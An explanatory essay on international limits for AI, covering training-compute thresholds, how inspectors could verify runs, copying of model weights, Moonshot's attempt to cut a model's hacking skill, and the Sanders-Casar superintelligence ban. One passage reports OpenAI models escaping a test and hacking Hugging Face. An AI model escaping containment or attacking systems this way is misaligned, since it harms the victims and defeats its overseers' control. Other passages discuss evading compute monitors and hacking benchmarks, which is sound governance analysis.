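Engineers can estimate training compute from the model or from the hardware. Training a language model takes about six operations per token (a word or piece of a word) for every parameter the model uses to process it. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters for each one, so training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

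The hardware estimate multiplies the number of chips by the running time and by the useful operations each chip performs per second. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours (9.6 billion chip-seconds) for the same work. Dividing the total number of operations by the chip-seconds gives 3.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second for each chip, a believable speed for the chips DeepSeek used. An inspector could compare the two estimates, so a developer who lied about one would have to falsify the other to match.

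A treaty would have to define its unit of computation, as the 1922 naval treaty defined the ton as 2,240 pounds. Chips process shorter numbers faster, so the same hardware can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in a given time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* counts either the operations actually performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer could not lower its total by switching to shorter numbers.

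Governments also have to decide which stages count toward a threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports disagreement over whether to count only pre-training, or post-training and inference as well. A model that used 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in pre-training and 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in post-training would be below a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> if only pre-training counted and above it if both did. This choice matters more as post-training takes up a larger share of the compute.

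### Laws that already use a threshold

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. This total includes the computation used for post-training and for generating synthetic training data. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

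In the United States, a 2023 executive order by Joe Biden required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. Several states have since passed their own laws, and those in California and New York use the same threshold. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 and places extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Master of Something's *The AI Regulation Map*. Illinois followed in mid-2026 with a law based on the other two (KPMG, 2026). The three laws focus on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

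None of these laws forbids a training run of any size. They use training compute to determine which developers have duties, much as the chemical convention uses tonnage to determine which factories must file declarations. Large developers can still cause harm that these duties don't cover. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen its law, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The existing law had not covered the incident, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

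California may now go further. In November 2026 the state published recommendations for independent testing at every stage of training and for state power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

### What a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes

An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. In training it reaches perhaps 40 percent of that, or about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>, because chips spend time waiting for data from one another. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP therefore needs about 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> chip-seconds. Finishing in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, takes about 29,000 chips. Each draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, for a total of about 40 megawatts.

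Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so 29,000 would have cost around $900 million. Few organisations could buy that many, and a site using 40 megawatts is hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts.

The same run needs fewer chips if they are newer. Nvidia's GB200, which many data centres installed in 2025 and 2026, has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> 16-bit operations per second. At 40 percent of that speed, the run would need about 11,600 chips, which would draw 23 megawatts at roughly 2 kilowatts each. If the developer could do all the work with 8-bit numbers at the same efficiency, it would need about half as many chips and 12 megawatts.

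The next table applies the H100 figures to other thresholds. Its last column shows how long a run at each threshold would take using all of Colossus 2, which has the computing power of about 1.16 million H100s.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it appears | H100s for a 100-day run | Power | Time on all of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> | MIRI draft: monitoring begins | 3 | 4 kilowatts | 22 seconds |
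| 10<sup>23</sup> | MIRI draft: ban on post-training | 29 | 40 kilowatts | 4 minutes |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | MIRI draft: ban on all training | 290 | 0.4 megawatts | 36 minutes |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | European Union | 2,900 | 4 megawatts | 6 hours |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | California, New York | 29,000 | 40 megawatts | 2.5 days |

A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations on its own site has much in common with a battleship under construction. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations needs a few racks of servers and about as much electricity as a few hundred American homes. The strictest proposals cover runs of this smaller size, which least resemble warships.

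Large training runs can also be sped up far more than shipbuilding could. A battleship took about three years to build however badly its owner wanted it, but an owner with enough chips can finish a large run in days, as the last column shows. The run in the example takes 100 days because of the number of chips chosen for it.

### A cap that does not depend on purpose

A limit on all training runs above a certain size would apply equally to a bank, a university and an army. Inspectors would have to establish a run's size but not the model's purpose, so the limit, like the one on battleships, would avoid the main difficulty with a purpose-based rule.

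The inspectors would still have to tell training from other work. Satellites can locate a data center but cannot show what its chips are computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that electricity use can reveal a large cluster and give a rough figure for its total operations. Electricity use alone cannot show whether the cluster was training a model or simulating the climate. The problem is worst at the biggest sites, where a training run can take up a small share of the chips. A 100-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would occupy only about 2.5 percent of Colossus 2, and the other chips could be running models for customers.

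Unlike the limit on battleships, such a cap also stops civilian work, which is its main drawback. Private companies do most of the largest training runs and sell the results to civilians. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under its rules, people could keep using those models, but nobody could train a successor on the same scale.

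The draft tries to soften this with exceptions for safety tests, self-driving cars, medical technology and other work that the head of its technical body considers safe. Some of these runs could be larger than the ban otherwise allows. The exceptions are sensible, but they make the rule depend on purpose again, since someone must decide whether a large medical model is really for medicine. That decision would at least come before training, when officials could examine the code and data, and either the United States or China could veto it.

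The amount of civilian work a cap affects also changes over time. In October 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, attacked a draft bill by Anthropic that classed models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP as frontier systems. He argued that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He has a point that the bill would cover more companies over time. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP takes about 1,200 GB200 chips running for 100 days, which is within reach of many start-ups, and each new generation of chips will reduce the number needed.

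An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and $100 million in training costs. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, critics feared that a fixed threshold would come to cover routine models while missing smaller ones that reached worrying abilities more efficiently. Both errors can happen at once, because cheaper computing pushes ordinary models over the threshold while better methods let dangerous ones stay below it.

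For battleships, the naval powers limited each navy's total as well as the size of each ship. A rule that only forbids runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP doesn't limit the total amount of computation, and Colossus 2 could carry out about 4,000 runs of that size in 100 days. The 1922 treaty similarly limited the size of each cruiser but not the number, and the powers kept building them. Many small models may not match one large one, just as a squadron of cruisers did not equal a battleship. But researchers also use small runs to test new methods, and the methods they discover could make every later run more effective.

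The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 is in one respect a closer precedent for limits on large training runs than the warship treaties are, because it limited the size of an event, not the number of weapons either side owned. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to hold no underground nuclear test above 150 kilotons. The two governments argued for years over how well earthquake instruments could measure an explosion, and the treaty took effect only in 1990, after they had agreed on better ways to check compliance.

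### Daley's agreement on declared runs

Under Daley's agreement, the United States and China could still carry out large training runs but would have to declare them. It would cover runs above a set amount of computation on specified types of chip, and only an undeclared or unmonitored run would break it. National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large clusters to keep records that reveal any tampering. A joint secretariat would receive narrow reports based on these records. If something looked wrong, it could ask for managed access, as chemical weapons inspectors do. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what would follow.

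Such a deal is worth having only if both sides value warning more than secrecy. Daley thinks this plausible when both expect to keep developing AI, neither expects a small lead to become permanent, and hiding a run would gain a country less than it might lose in an emergency race to catch up. If a lead could be decisive, the country in front would do better to hide its work. Assuming that neither side expects such a lead is demanding, because fear of one is among the main reasons governments want to watch each other's runs. The deal would also need help from other countries that host the chips.

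Daley places training clusters between missile silos and biotechnology, two technologies that Vaynman and Volpe had compared. Silos are large and fixed, and a rival can watch them from a distance. Biotechnology is much harder to monitor, since the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and an inspector who examines it may see valuable processes unrelated to weapons. A training cluster resembles a silo from outside because it is an industrial site that needs a lot of power and cooling. Inside it is more like a fermenter, since the same machines may do permitted research, run commercial products and analyse intelligence.

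To confirm that a run stayed below a threshold, a monitor might ask how many chips the site had, how the operator had connected them, how busy they were and what data passed between them. It might also want to see the training itself. Each answer would reveal more than whether the run complied. Over time, even short reports that a run had begun or ended would show how often a laboratory ran experiments. Records of breakdowns would show how reliable a country's computing was. An analyst could combine these with satellite pictures, job advertisements and scientific papers to estimate when a rival's next model was due.

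Better analysis of such records could expose still more, and domestic politics could increase demand for them. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which describes an argument over tests in underground caverns. A large enough cavern muffles an explosion, so a country could in theory hide a test there. Opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy and treated any chance of cheating as unacceptable. Supporters replied that digging the cavern would be difficult and would leave other evidence. Both sides made technical claims, but the science did not settle how much risk to accept.

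Negotiators of a compute threshold would likewise have to decide how large a hidden training run the verification system must be able to catch, how quickly, and with what probability. Opponents could present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that the agreement was worthless. The naval treaty suggests that governments can resist this argument when they want an agreement, since the five powers signed without any inspectors. But each power could watch the others' slipways for years and had plenty of time to correct a mistake.

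Daley recommends testing monitoring systems jointly before governments commit themselves to negotiating positions. An international group of seismologists and other experts did this for nuclear tests, and its work later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but the process took two decades. AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises. Monitoring would also have to work during a run, because there is no warning if a forbidden run is found only after somebody has copied the model. At a site the size of Colossus 2, even a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP could be over before a weekly report arrived.

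### How inspectors might check a run

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed survey of monitoring methods. It considers any computing that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, and sets no threshold in FLOP. It divides verification into checking that declared work is what the operator says it is and checking that no undeclared work is happening in known or hidden data centres.

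Researchers describe six kinds of evidence about large training runs. Chips could record their own activity, separate devices could tap the data moving between chips, and sensors could measure physical signs such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Each could in principle provide useful assurance on its own, so anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once.

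In the method that uses sensors, the operator declares what its chips did and keeps the code and data. Inspectors have part of the declared work repeated on a small, secure set of computers to see whether the results match. They also calculate from the declaration how much computing the site should have done, and compare that with the amount implied by the power meter readings. A large gap suggests that some chips were doing undeclared work.

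How precise an audit must be depends on the threshold. In 100 days Colossus 2 can perform about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations. An undeclared run of 10<sup>26</sup> would be 2.5 percent of that, which inspectors might notice in a good audit. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> would be 0.025 percent. A chemical plant could probably divert a larger share of its phosgene without inspectors noticing. Inspectors could not find a run that small from power meters alone, because different programs do different amounts of calculation with the same electricity.

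Devices that record data traffic could be more precise. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to monitor everything that enters or leaves a data centre. The monitor would store only a time and a hash, which is a short code calculated from the data that changes if the data changes. If inspectors later asked about a certain hour, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the stored codes, and any undeclared work would leave traffic that it could not explain.

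This method is a promising answer to part of Daley's problem because the codes do not reveal a model or a customer's question, although the times could still show when a laboratory was busy. Inspectors would also need a further test to establish that a declared job was not a forbidden training run.

Most of this equipment does not exist in a form that a hostile government would find hard to defeat. Baker and colleagues say that states could start the whistleblower and interview programmes fairly soon, but that cheats could probably get round the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers have made substantial progress. The naval powers needed no such equipment to count battleships, though they did rely on intelligence services. Those services would remain useful for AI because a large training run involves many people who might talk.

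*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes putting inspectors inside data centres rather than waiting for better devices. A developer planning any run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would have to report it beforehand and provide all the code, the training data and an estimate of the total computation. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing and check that it used only methods on an approved list. They could not take data away, but the agreement's technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it showed worrying abilities.

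For this to work, inspectors must know where the chips are. The draft would require countries to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared site within 120 days. Sixteen H100s running with 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed would reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Someone could therefore do a small run on an undeclared cluster of that size, but a forbidden run would be impractical.

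This is far more intrusive than anything in the naval or chemical treaties. A Chinese official could stop an American company's training run, and an American official could do the same in China. The draft admits that inspections might leak secrets and that the United States would give up its lead in AI, but argues that these drawbacks are smaller than the risk of human extinction. A government that shares this view might accept the inspectors, but according to the draft, neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025.

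Other designs would rely more on hardware for enforcement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training runs above a critical threshold. Governments could deny developers the necessary chips, or require large clusters to have controls that let only authorised users exceed the threshold. Preventing a run would give better protection than reporting it afterwards, but it would also worry any country that suspected a rival might gain control of the button.

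Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that they pay most attention to controlling chips at declared sites and much less to finding undeclared ones. A low threshold calls for the opposite emphasis because, in their analysis, finding hidden sites would become impossible first as the threshold fell, while governments could still monitor registered chips and track new ones. Their study considers only technical feasibility, not law, cost or sovereignty, so the practical limits may come sooner.

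### Why a fixed threshold loses its meaning

Training compute may be an AI equivalent of naval tonnage, although R Street says there is none. It has a definite unit, engineers can estimate it from two kinds of evidence, and large amounts are difficult to conceal. It has served as a rough guide to a model's general ability, as tonnage did to a ship's fighting power. Its weakness as a measure is that the same amount of compute produces a more capable model every year.

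A 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models fell by a factor of three each year, slightly faster than the halving every nine months that Lamberth and Scharre reported for image recognition. At the rate for language models, a developer could match a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train today with the following amounts of computation.

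| Years from now | FLOP needed | H100s for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 9,600 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3,200 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 360 |
| 8 | 1.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 4 or 5 |

Nobody knows whether the trend will continue for eight years, so the last row is not a forecast. The trend could also speed up. According to the same study, one invention, the transformer (the design behind modern language models), cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. AI companies are also trying to use AI to design better AI, which may produce improvements faster than human researchers did.

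*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would restrict research into more efficient methods, because a cap on computation achieves little if each operation keeps becoming more useful. It would monitor the few thousand to tens of thousands of people able to do such research through interviews, intelligence and reports from colleagues. This is a large departure from the naval treaty of 1922, which did not forbid anyone to design a better boiler. Restricting research would also affect civilian scientists much more directly than banning very large runs.

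Developers can also improve a model's results after training by using more computation on each question. A model with 37 billion active parameters needs about two operations per parameter for each token it produces, so a short answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 7 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations. If the model first reasons through a problem for 100,000 tokens, it uses a hundred times as many operations and may solve problems it would otherwise get wrong. That is still only about two billionths of the computation used to train DeepSeek's V3, and a threshold for training does not count it. Daley concludes that training compute is a useful warning sign for now but cannot be a permanent measure of ability.

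A developer may also divide a run between several sites, sometimes for commercial reasons such as a shortage of power in one place. Inspectors then have to add up computation across buildings, companies and perhaps countries to know whether the run exceeded the limit. Daley treats this as an accounting problem, different from finding a secret site. The American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies already counts linked data centres together, but only one government has to apply it. Under a treaty, several governments would have to share their records and agree on what counted as one run.

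### Article XXI and the revision of limits

The 1922 naval treaty allowed for changes in technology. Under Article XXI, as printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, any power could call a conference if a change of circumstances materially affected its naval security. The article also required the United States to arrange a conference on "possible technical and scientific developments" as soon as possible after the treaty had been in force for eight years. The treaty took effect on 17 August 1923, so this conference was due after August 1931.

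Eight years was a reasonable interval for battleships. Britain's *Nelson*, begun in 1922, and the American *North Carolina*, begun in 1937, were both close to 35,000 tons, and each carried nine 16-inch guns. The newer ship was about five knots faster but had thinner side armour. Fifteen years of progress let designers do more with the same tonnage, but a 35,000-ton ship was still clearly a battleship, and a much smaller ship could not match it.

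The powers met in London in January 1930, before the technical review was due. They kept the 35,000-ton limit and extended the definition of an aircraft carrier to carriers of any size. The 1922 text had covered only those above 10,000 tons, and Japan had begun a smaller one, *Ryujo*, that would not have counted towards its total. *Ryujo* is a fair example of how a threshold encourages states to build just below it. The negotiators could close this gap because a small carrier was as easy to recognise as a large one.

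A compute threshold would need much more frequent attention. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, would have governments meet at least once a year to review the threshold, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could change a threshold immediately if delay would threaten security, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

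The need for agreement matters more for AI than it did for ships. Article XXI also let the powers amend the naval treaty only by mutual consent, but a tonnage limit left unchanged would have meant nearly the same as before. If governments failed to agree on a new compute threshold, the old one would stay in force while the models it allowed became steadily more capable. A government that wanted a looser limit could therefore get one by refusing to negotiate.

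Drafters could reverse that advantage by making the threshold fall automatically each year unless both sides agreed to stop it. However, a lower threshold is harder to enforce. On the H100 figures, the power needed for a 100-day run equivalent to today's 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would drop from 40 megawatts to below 10 in little more than a year. After that, governments could no longer rely on satellites to find a site built for such a run, and enforcement would depend mainly on how completely they had registered the chips.

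## Trained models and their uses

A limit on training can only work before training ends. Afterwards the developer has a file of model weights, which is less like a warship than any other part of AI. The file is easy to copy and cannot be recalled once it is public, and the same weights produce the model's civilian and military skills.

### Copying and publishing weights

The Beijing company Moonshot released the model Kimi K3 in July 2026 and made its weights public soon afterwards. The download is 1.4 terabytes, according to the news site Forkast. That fits on a portable drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection, which many homes have, can copy it in a little over three hours.

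Article XVIII of the 1922 naval treaty forbade the signatories to give, sell or otherwise transfer a warship that might join a foreign navy. The rule was easy to police because warships were few and a seller had to part with the ship. A developer that publishes a model's weights, however, keeps its own copy and supplies every country at once. A government could ban publication in advance, but if a thief released the weights anyway, it could not recall the copies.

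Users still need chips to run the model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so K3's weights would fill 18 of them. A university or a criminal gang could rent the three ordinary eight-chip servers needed, or a single server with newer chips. Running K3 would slightly exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100s for undeclared clusters, but many models are far smaller.

A developer that keeps a model's weights and sells access over the internet can restrict that access, monitor use and update its safeguards. All of this becomes harder once the weights have spread, as Baptista (2026) explains in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

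### Removing one skill from a model

The British and American government institutes that test AI models jointly examined K3's hacking skills before its weights were released (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Forkast reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for leading American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

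Users can quickly strip the safeguards from a published model. A developer might do better never to teach the model a dangerous skill. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. The company's Kimi site describes it as K3 with much more post-training.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily during training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in its general training data and to security exercises for which it rewarded the model. It removed both from the training of the version meant for release, but kept the general programming exercises. It also trained a version with both included, for comparison.

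Moonshot tested the models on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system, with the usual defences switched on. Each model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint. It succeeded if it made the program run code of the model's choosing within three attempts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

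| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The extra training raised the score by 57 points, and removing the hacking material lowered it by fewer than 10. The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But an attacker can usually try several flaws and needs only one to work, so a model that succeeds four times in five is still very useful to him.

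One likely reason for the small effect is that hacking is so close to programming. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how that code will handle strange input, write a program and try again when that fails. A programmer fixing a bug does much the same, and Moonshot kept the exercises that teach these skills.

The experiment fits this explanation but cannot establish it. Moonshot's filter may have missed some material, and K3.1 Pro was built from K3, which had already learned from its own training data. A stricter filter, applied from the beginning, might remove more of the hacking skill. It would also matter how much ordinary programming skill the model lost in the process, because a developer could always remove the hacking skill by making the model useless.

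Other dangerous skills may be easier to separate. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained language models from scratch on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological weapons. The filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of that subject but barely affected their ability in others. The models also resisted 10,000 steps of further training intended to restore the knowledge. They had only 6.9 billion parameters, against K3's 2.8 trillion, and could still use dangerous facts that a user pasted into a question. Still, the result suggests that developers can leave out specialised knowledge more cleanly than one use of a general skill.

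Attack and defence may be even harder to separate. The Chinese company Z.ai rewarded its model GLM-5.3 for finding security flaws, a skill defenders need. The model also got better at building attacks, by more than Z.ai had intended, and the company delayed publishing the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it compared K3.1 Pro with closed models that had been public for at least three months. It did not promise that the model would be safe in absolute terms. On Moonshot's own test, the cuts moved the model from ahead of DeepSeek's to slightly behind it. This is a reasonable rule for one company, but the level it allows rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger model. The naval powers also measured themselves against one another, but they then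 agreed on fixed totals.

Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, especially those maintaining old software that rarely gets a security review. That is a real civilian benefit, and it depends on the same skill the company was trying to reduce.

### Choosing who may use a model

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability, did not offer it to the general public. It instead gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

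On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to the company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026). Anthropic had decided in April which organisations to trust, but from June its software also had to screen individual requests from people the company knew little about.

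Both arrangements resemble the chemical treaty's general-purpose criterion, except that a company does the inspectors' job. Anthropic can do this because the weights stay on computers where its own software handles every request. No treaty body monitors this closely how people use a chemical, or what they do with a copy of K3.1 Pro on their own servers.

Requests are still ambiguous, since a question about a flaw in a mail server may read the same whether the server's owner or a thief asks it. Checking who the user is helps, because a bank can prove it owns its network. An attacker might also split a job into pieces that each look innocent. A stricter filter would catch more of these but give honest security researchers the weaker model more often.

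These controls keep a dangerous skill from strangers, but an arms control agreement would have to keep it from governments. A company may find it hard to refuse its own government, and a rival government could not tell whether the company had refused. The controls also delayed the skill's spread only briefly. Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale about two months after announcing the first, and by October Moonshot was preparing to publish a model that could exploit most of the flaws in its test.

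### Defining a forbidden capability

Lawmakers could instead forbid any model that has certain abilities, whoever owns it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed this in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they announced on 3 September 2026 and unveiled as a bill on 23 September.

The definition changed between those dates. The early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The bill's definition is much narrower, because current models already match people at a broad range of tasks. Both versions also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment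 of humanity. The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules.

To stop anyone from building superintelligence, the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, and any one of them makes a system illegal. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe the traits below. The second column adds lawful work that requires a similar ability.

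| Precursor trait | Lawful work that needs a similar ability |
|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Writing and testing ordinary software |
| Getting round restrictions to hack into computers | Testing a hospital's network for weak points |
| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Developing medicines or running a reactor |
| Deceiving humans | Playing poker, or acting a difficult customer in staff training |
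| Modifying its own functions | Adapting to a new user or task |

Reason's main criticism is that the ban would cover AI that people already use. The sponsors said in their own press release that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Both abilities are on the list. Reason also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. It is debatable whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating it, but the bill also bans the capacity to "automate" AI research, with no such qualifier.

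The bill forbids people to possess, develop, fund or deploy such a system. K3.1 Pro's score suggests that it has the hacking trait, so an American who had downloaded the weights might be breaking the law by keeping them. Prison sentences could run to 20 years in some cases, and Reason notes that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The police would have no practical way to find every drive with a copy, and the law would not cover copies in other countries.

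Casar welcomed the prospect of medical breakthroughs and told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI. He is right, since many simple systems have none of the listed traits, but this does not answer Reason's point about the leading models. A better defence is that the sponsors meant the bill to cover those models. Sanders compared AI development to racing towards a cliff, and someone who thinks today's models are already dangerous would not want a law that exempted them.

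The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders also said in its announcement that the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. A developer might therefore be able to make an illegal model legal by removing the forbidden capability. Moonshot's results suggest that hacking ability would be very difficult to remove, at least with the method it used.

In November Casar suggested a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement. When asked how that would work, he referred to the larger bill, which, according to Reason, uses the term once and never defines it.

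The other common objection is the loss of civilian benefits. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, argued that the ban would sacrifice advances in medicine, science and productivity. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus (2026) opposes a permanent ban by one country alone, though he wants an AI agency and might accept a temporary pause. Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

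Vague terms would be a bigger problem in a treaty than in an American law. An American court could eventually decide what "greatly accelerate" means, but no court has authority over both the United States and China. The naval powers defined a capital ship by its weight and the calibre of its guns, so they had little to argue about. But a term like "could lead to" requires a forecast, and each government would have a motive to predict that its own models were harmless.

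China has proposed a narrower rule. Its draft export controls of October 2026 would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restict exports of tools that use AI to find software flaws, Baptista reports. The draft is strictest about the ability with the fewest civilian uses, as the chemical convention is with sarin. This should work for specialised tools. How officials would treat a general model that can both write malware and find flaws is less clear, especially if a Chinese company had published the weights, making them available to every foreign buyer.

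### Uses that governments can name

Because the model is so hard to classify, Vaynman and Volpe's advice to regulate behaviour is appealing. The clearest example is Biden and Xi's statement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, made in Lima on 16 November 2024. It concerns one act that only a few governments can carry out and that has no civilian version, so dual use was no obstacle to agreement.

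The statement is a political commitment with no legal force, so it did not bind Biden's successor. The accord that AI laboratories signed with the White House in September 2026 leaves weapons out, as Mahmood notes in the title, so it did not extend the statement.

A more basic weakness is that the statement covers the decision but not the information behind it. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the computers were wrong and told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight on clouds. A future officer with only a few minutes to decide, and an AI system that has never been wrong in his experience, might approve whatever it recommends. His government could still say truthfully that a human had made the decision.

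The London Naval Treaty of 1930 is a harder test of rules on use, because it restricted both the possession and the use of submarines. It capped each navy's submarine tonnage and forbade submarines to sink a merchant ship before putting the people aboard in a safe place, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or resisted a search. The tonnage limits expired at the end of 1936, but the rule on sinking merchant ships had no end date, and Germany accepted it in November 1936.

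The limit on submarine attacks against merchant ships did not survive the Second World War. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the passenger liner *Athenia* without warning. The submarine's captain later said he had mistaken the ship for an armed merchant cruiser. Britain then put guns on its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio, and Germany argued that such ships had lost their protection. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the United States ordered its submarines to attack Japanese shipping without restriction.

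Governments could count submarines without knowing anything about merchant ships, but a submarine captain who wanted to obey the rule on sinking had to decide whether each ship was really civilian, often through a periscope and at some risk to his crew. The rule on use moved the dual-use problem from the shipyard to the battle, where the captain had less time and worse information than a naval attaché. The rule also failed because both sides badly wanted to cut off their enemies' supplies.

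Negotiators on autonomous weapons face a similar difficulty. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. They asked a group of experts to draft the elements of an agreement by consensus and report to a review conference in November 2026. In November 2025, 156 states backed the effort in a UN General Assembly committee, but the United States and Russia voted against it. As of early December 2026, no treaty on autonomous weapons was in force.

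The experts' working text describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and attack it without human intervention in those tasks. This definition excludes a bank's image-recognition software, even if a weapon could use the same model. However, it may include some weapons that most navies want to keep. The Phalanx gun, which American warships have carried since 1980, is designed to detect and shoot down incoming missiles by itself because a sailor could not react in time.

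Drones are harder to classify. In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio links between drones and their operators, so manufacturers have added software that keeps following a target after the link fails. If the operator chose the target, a human arguably made the decision to attack. But software that can recognise a tank well enough to follow it may also be able to select one without an operator, and jamming gives an army a strong reason to use it that way.

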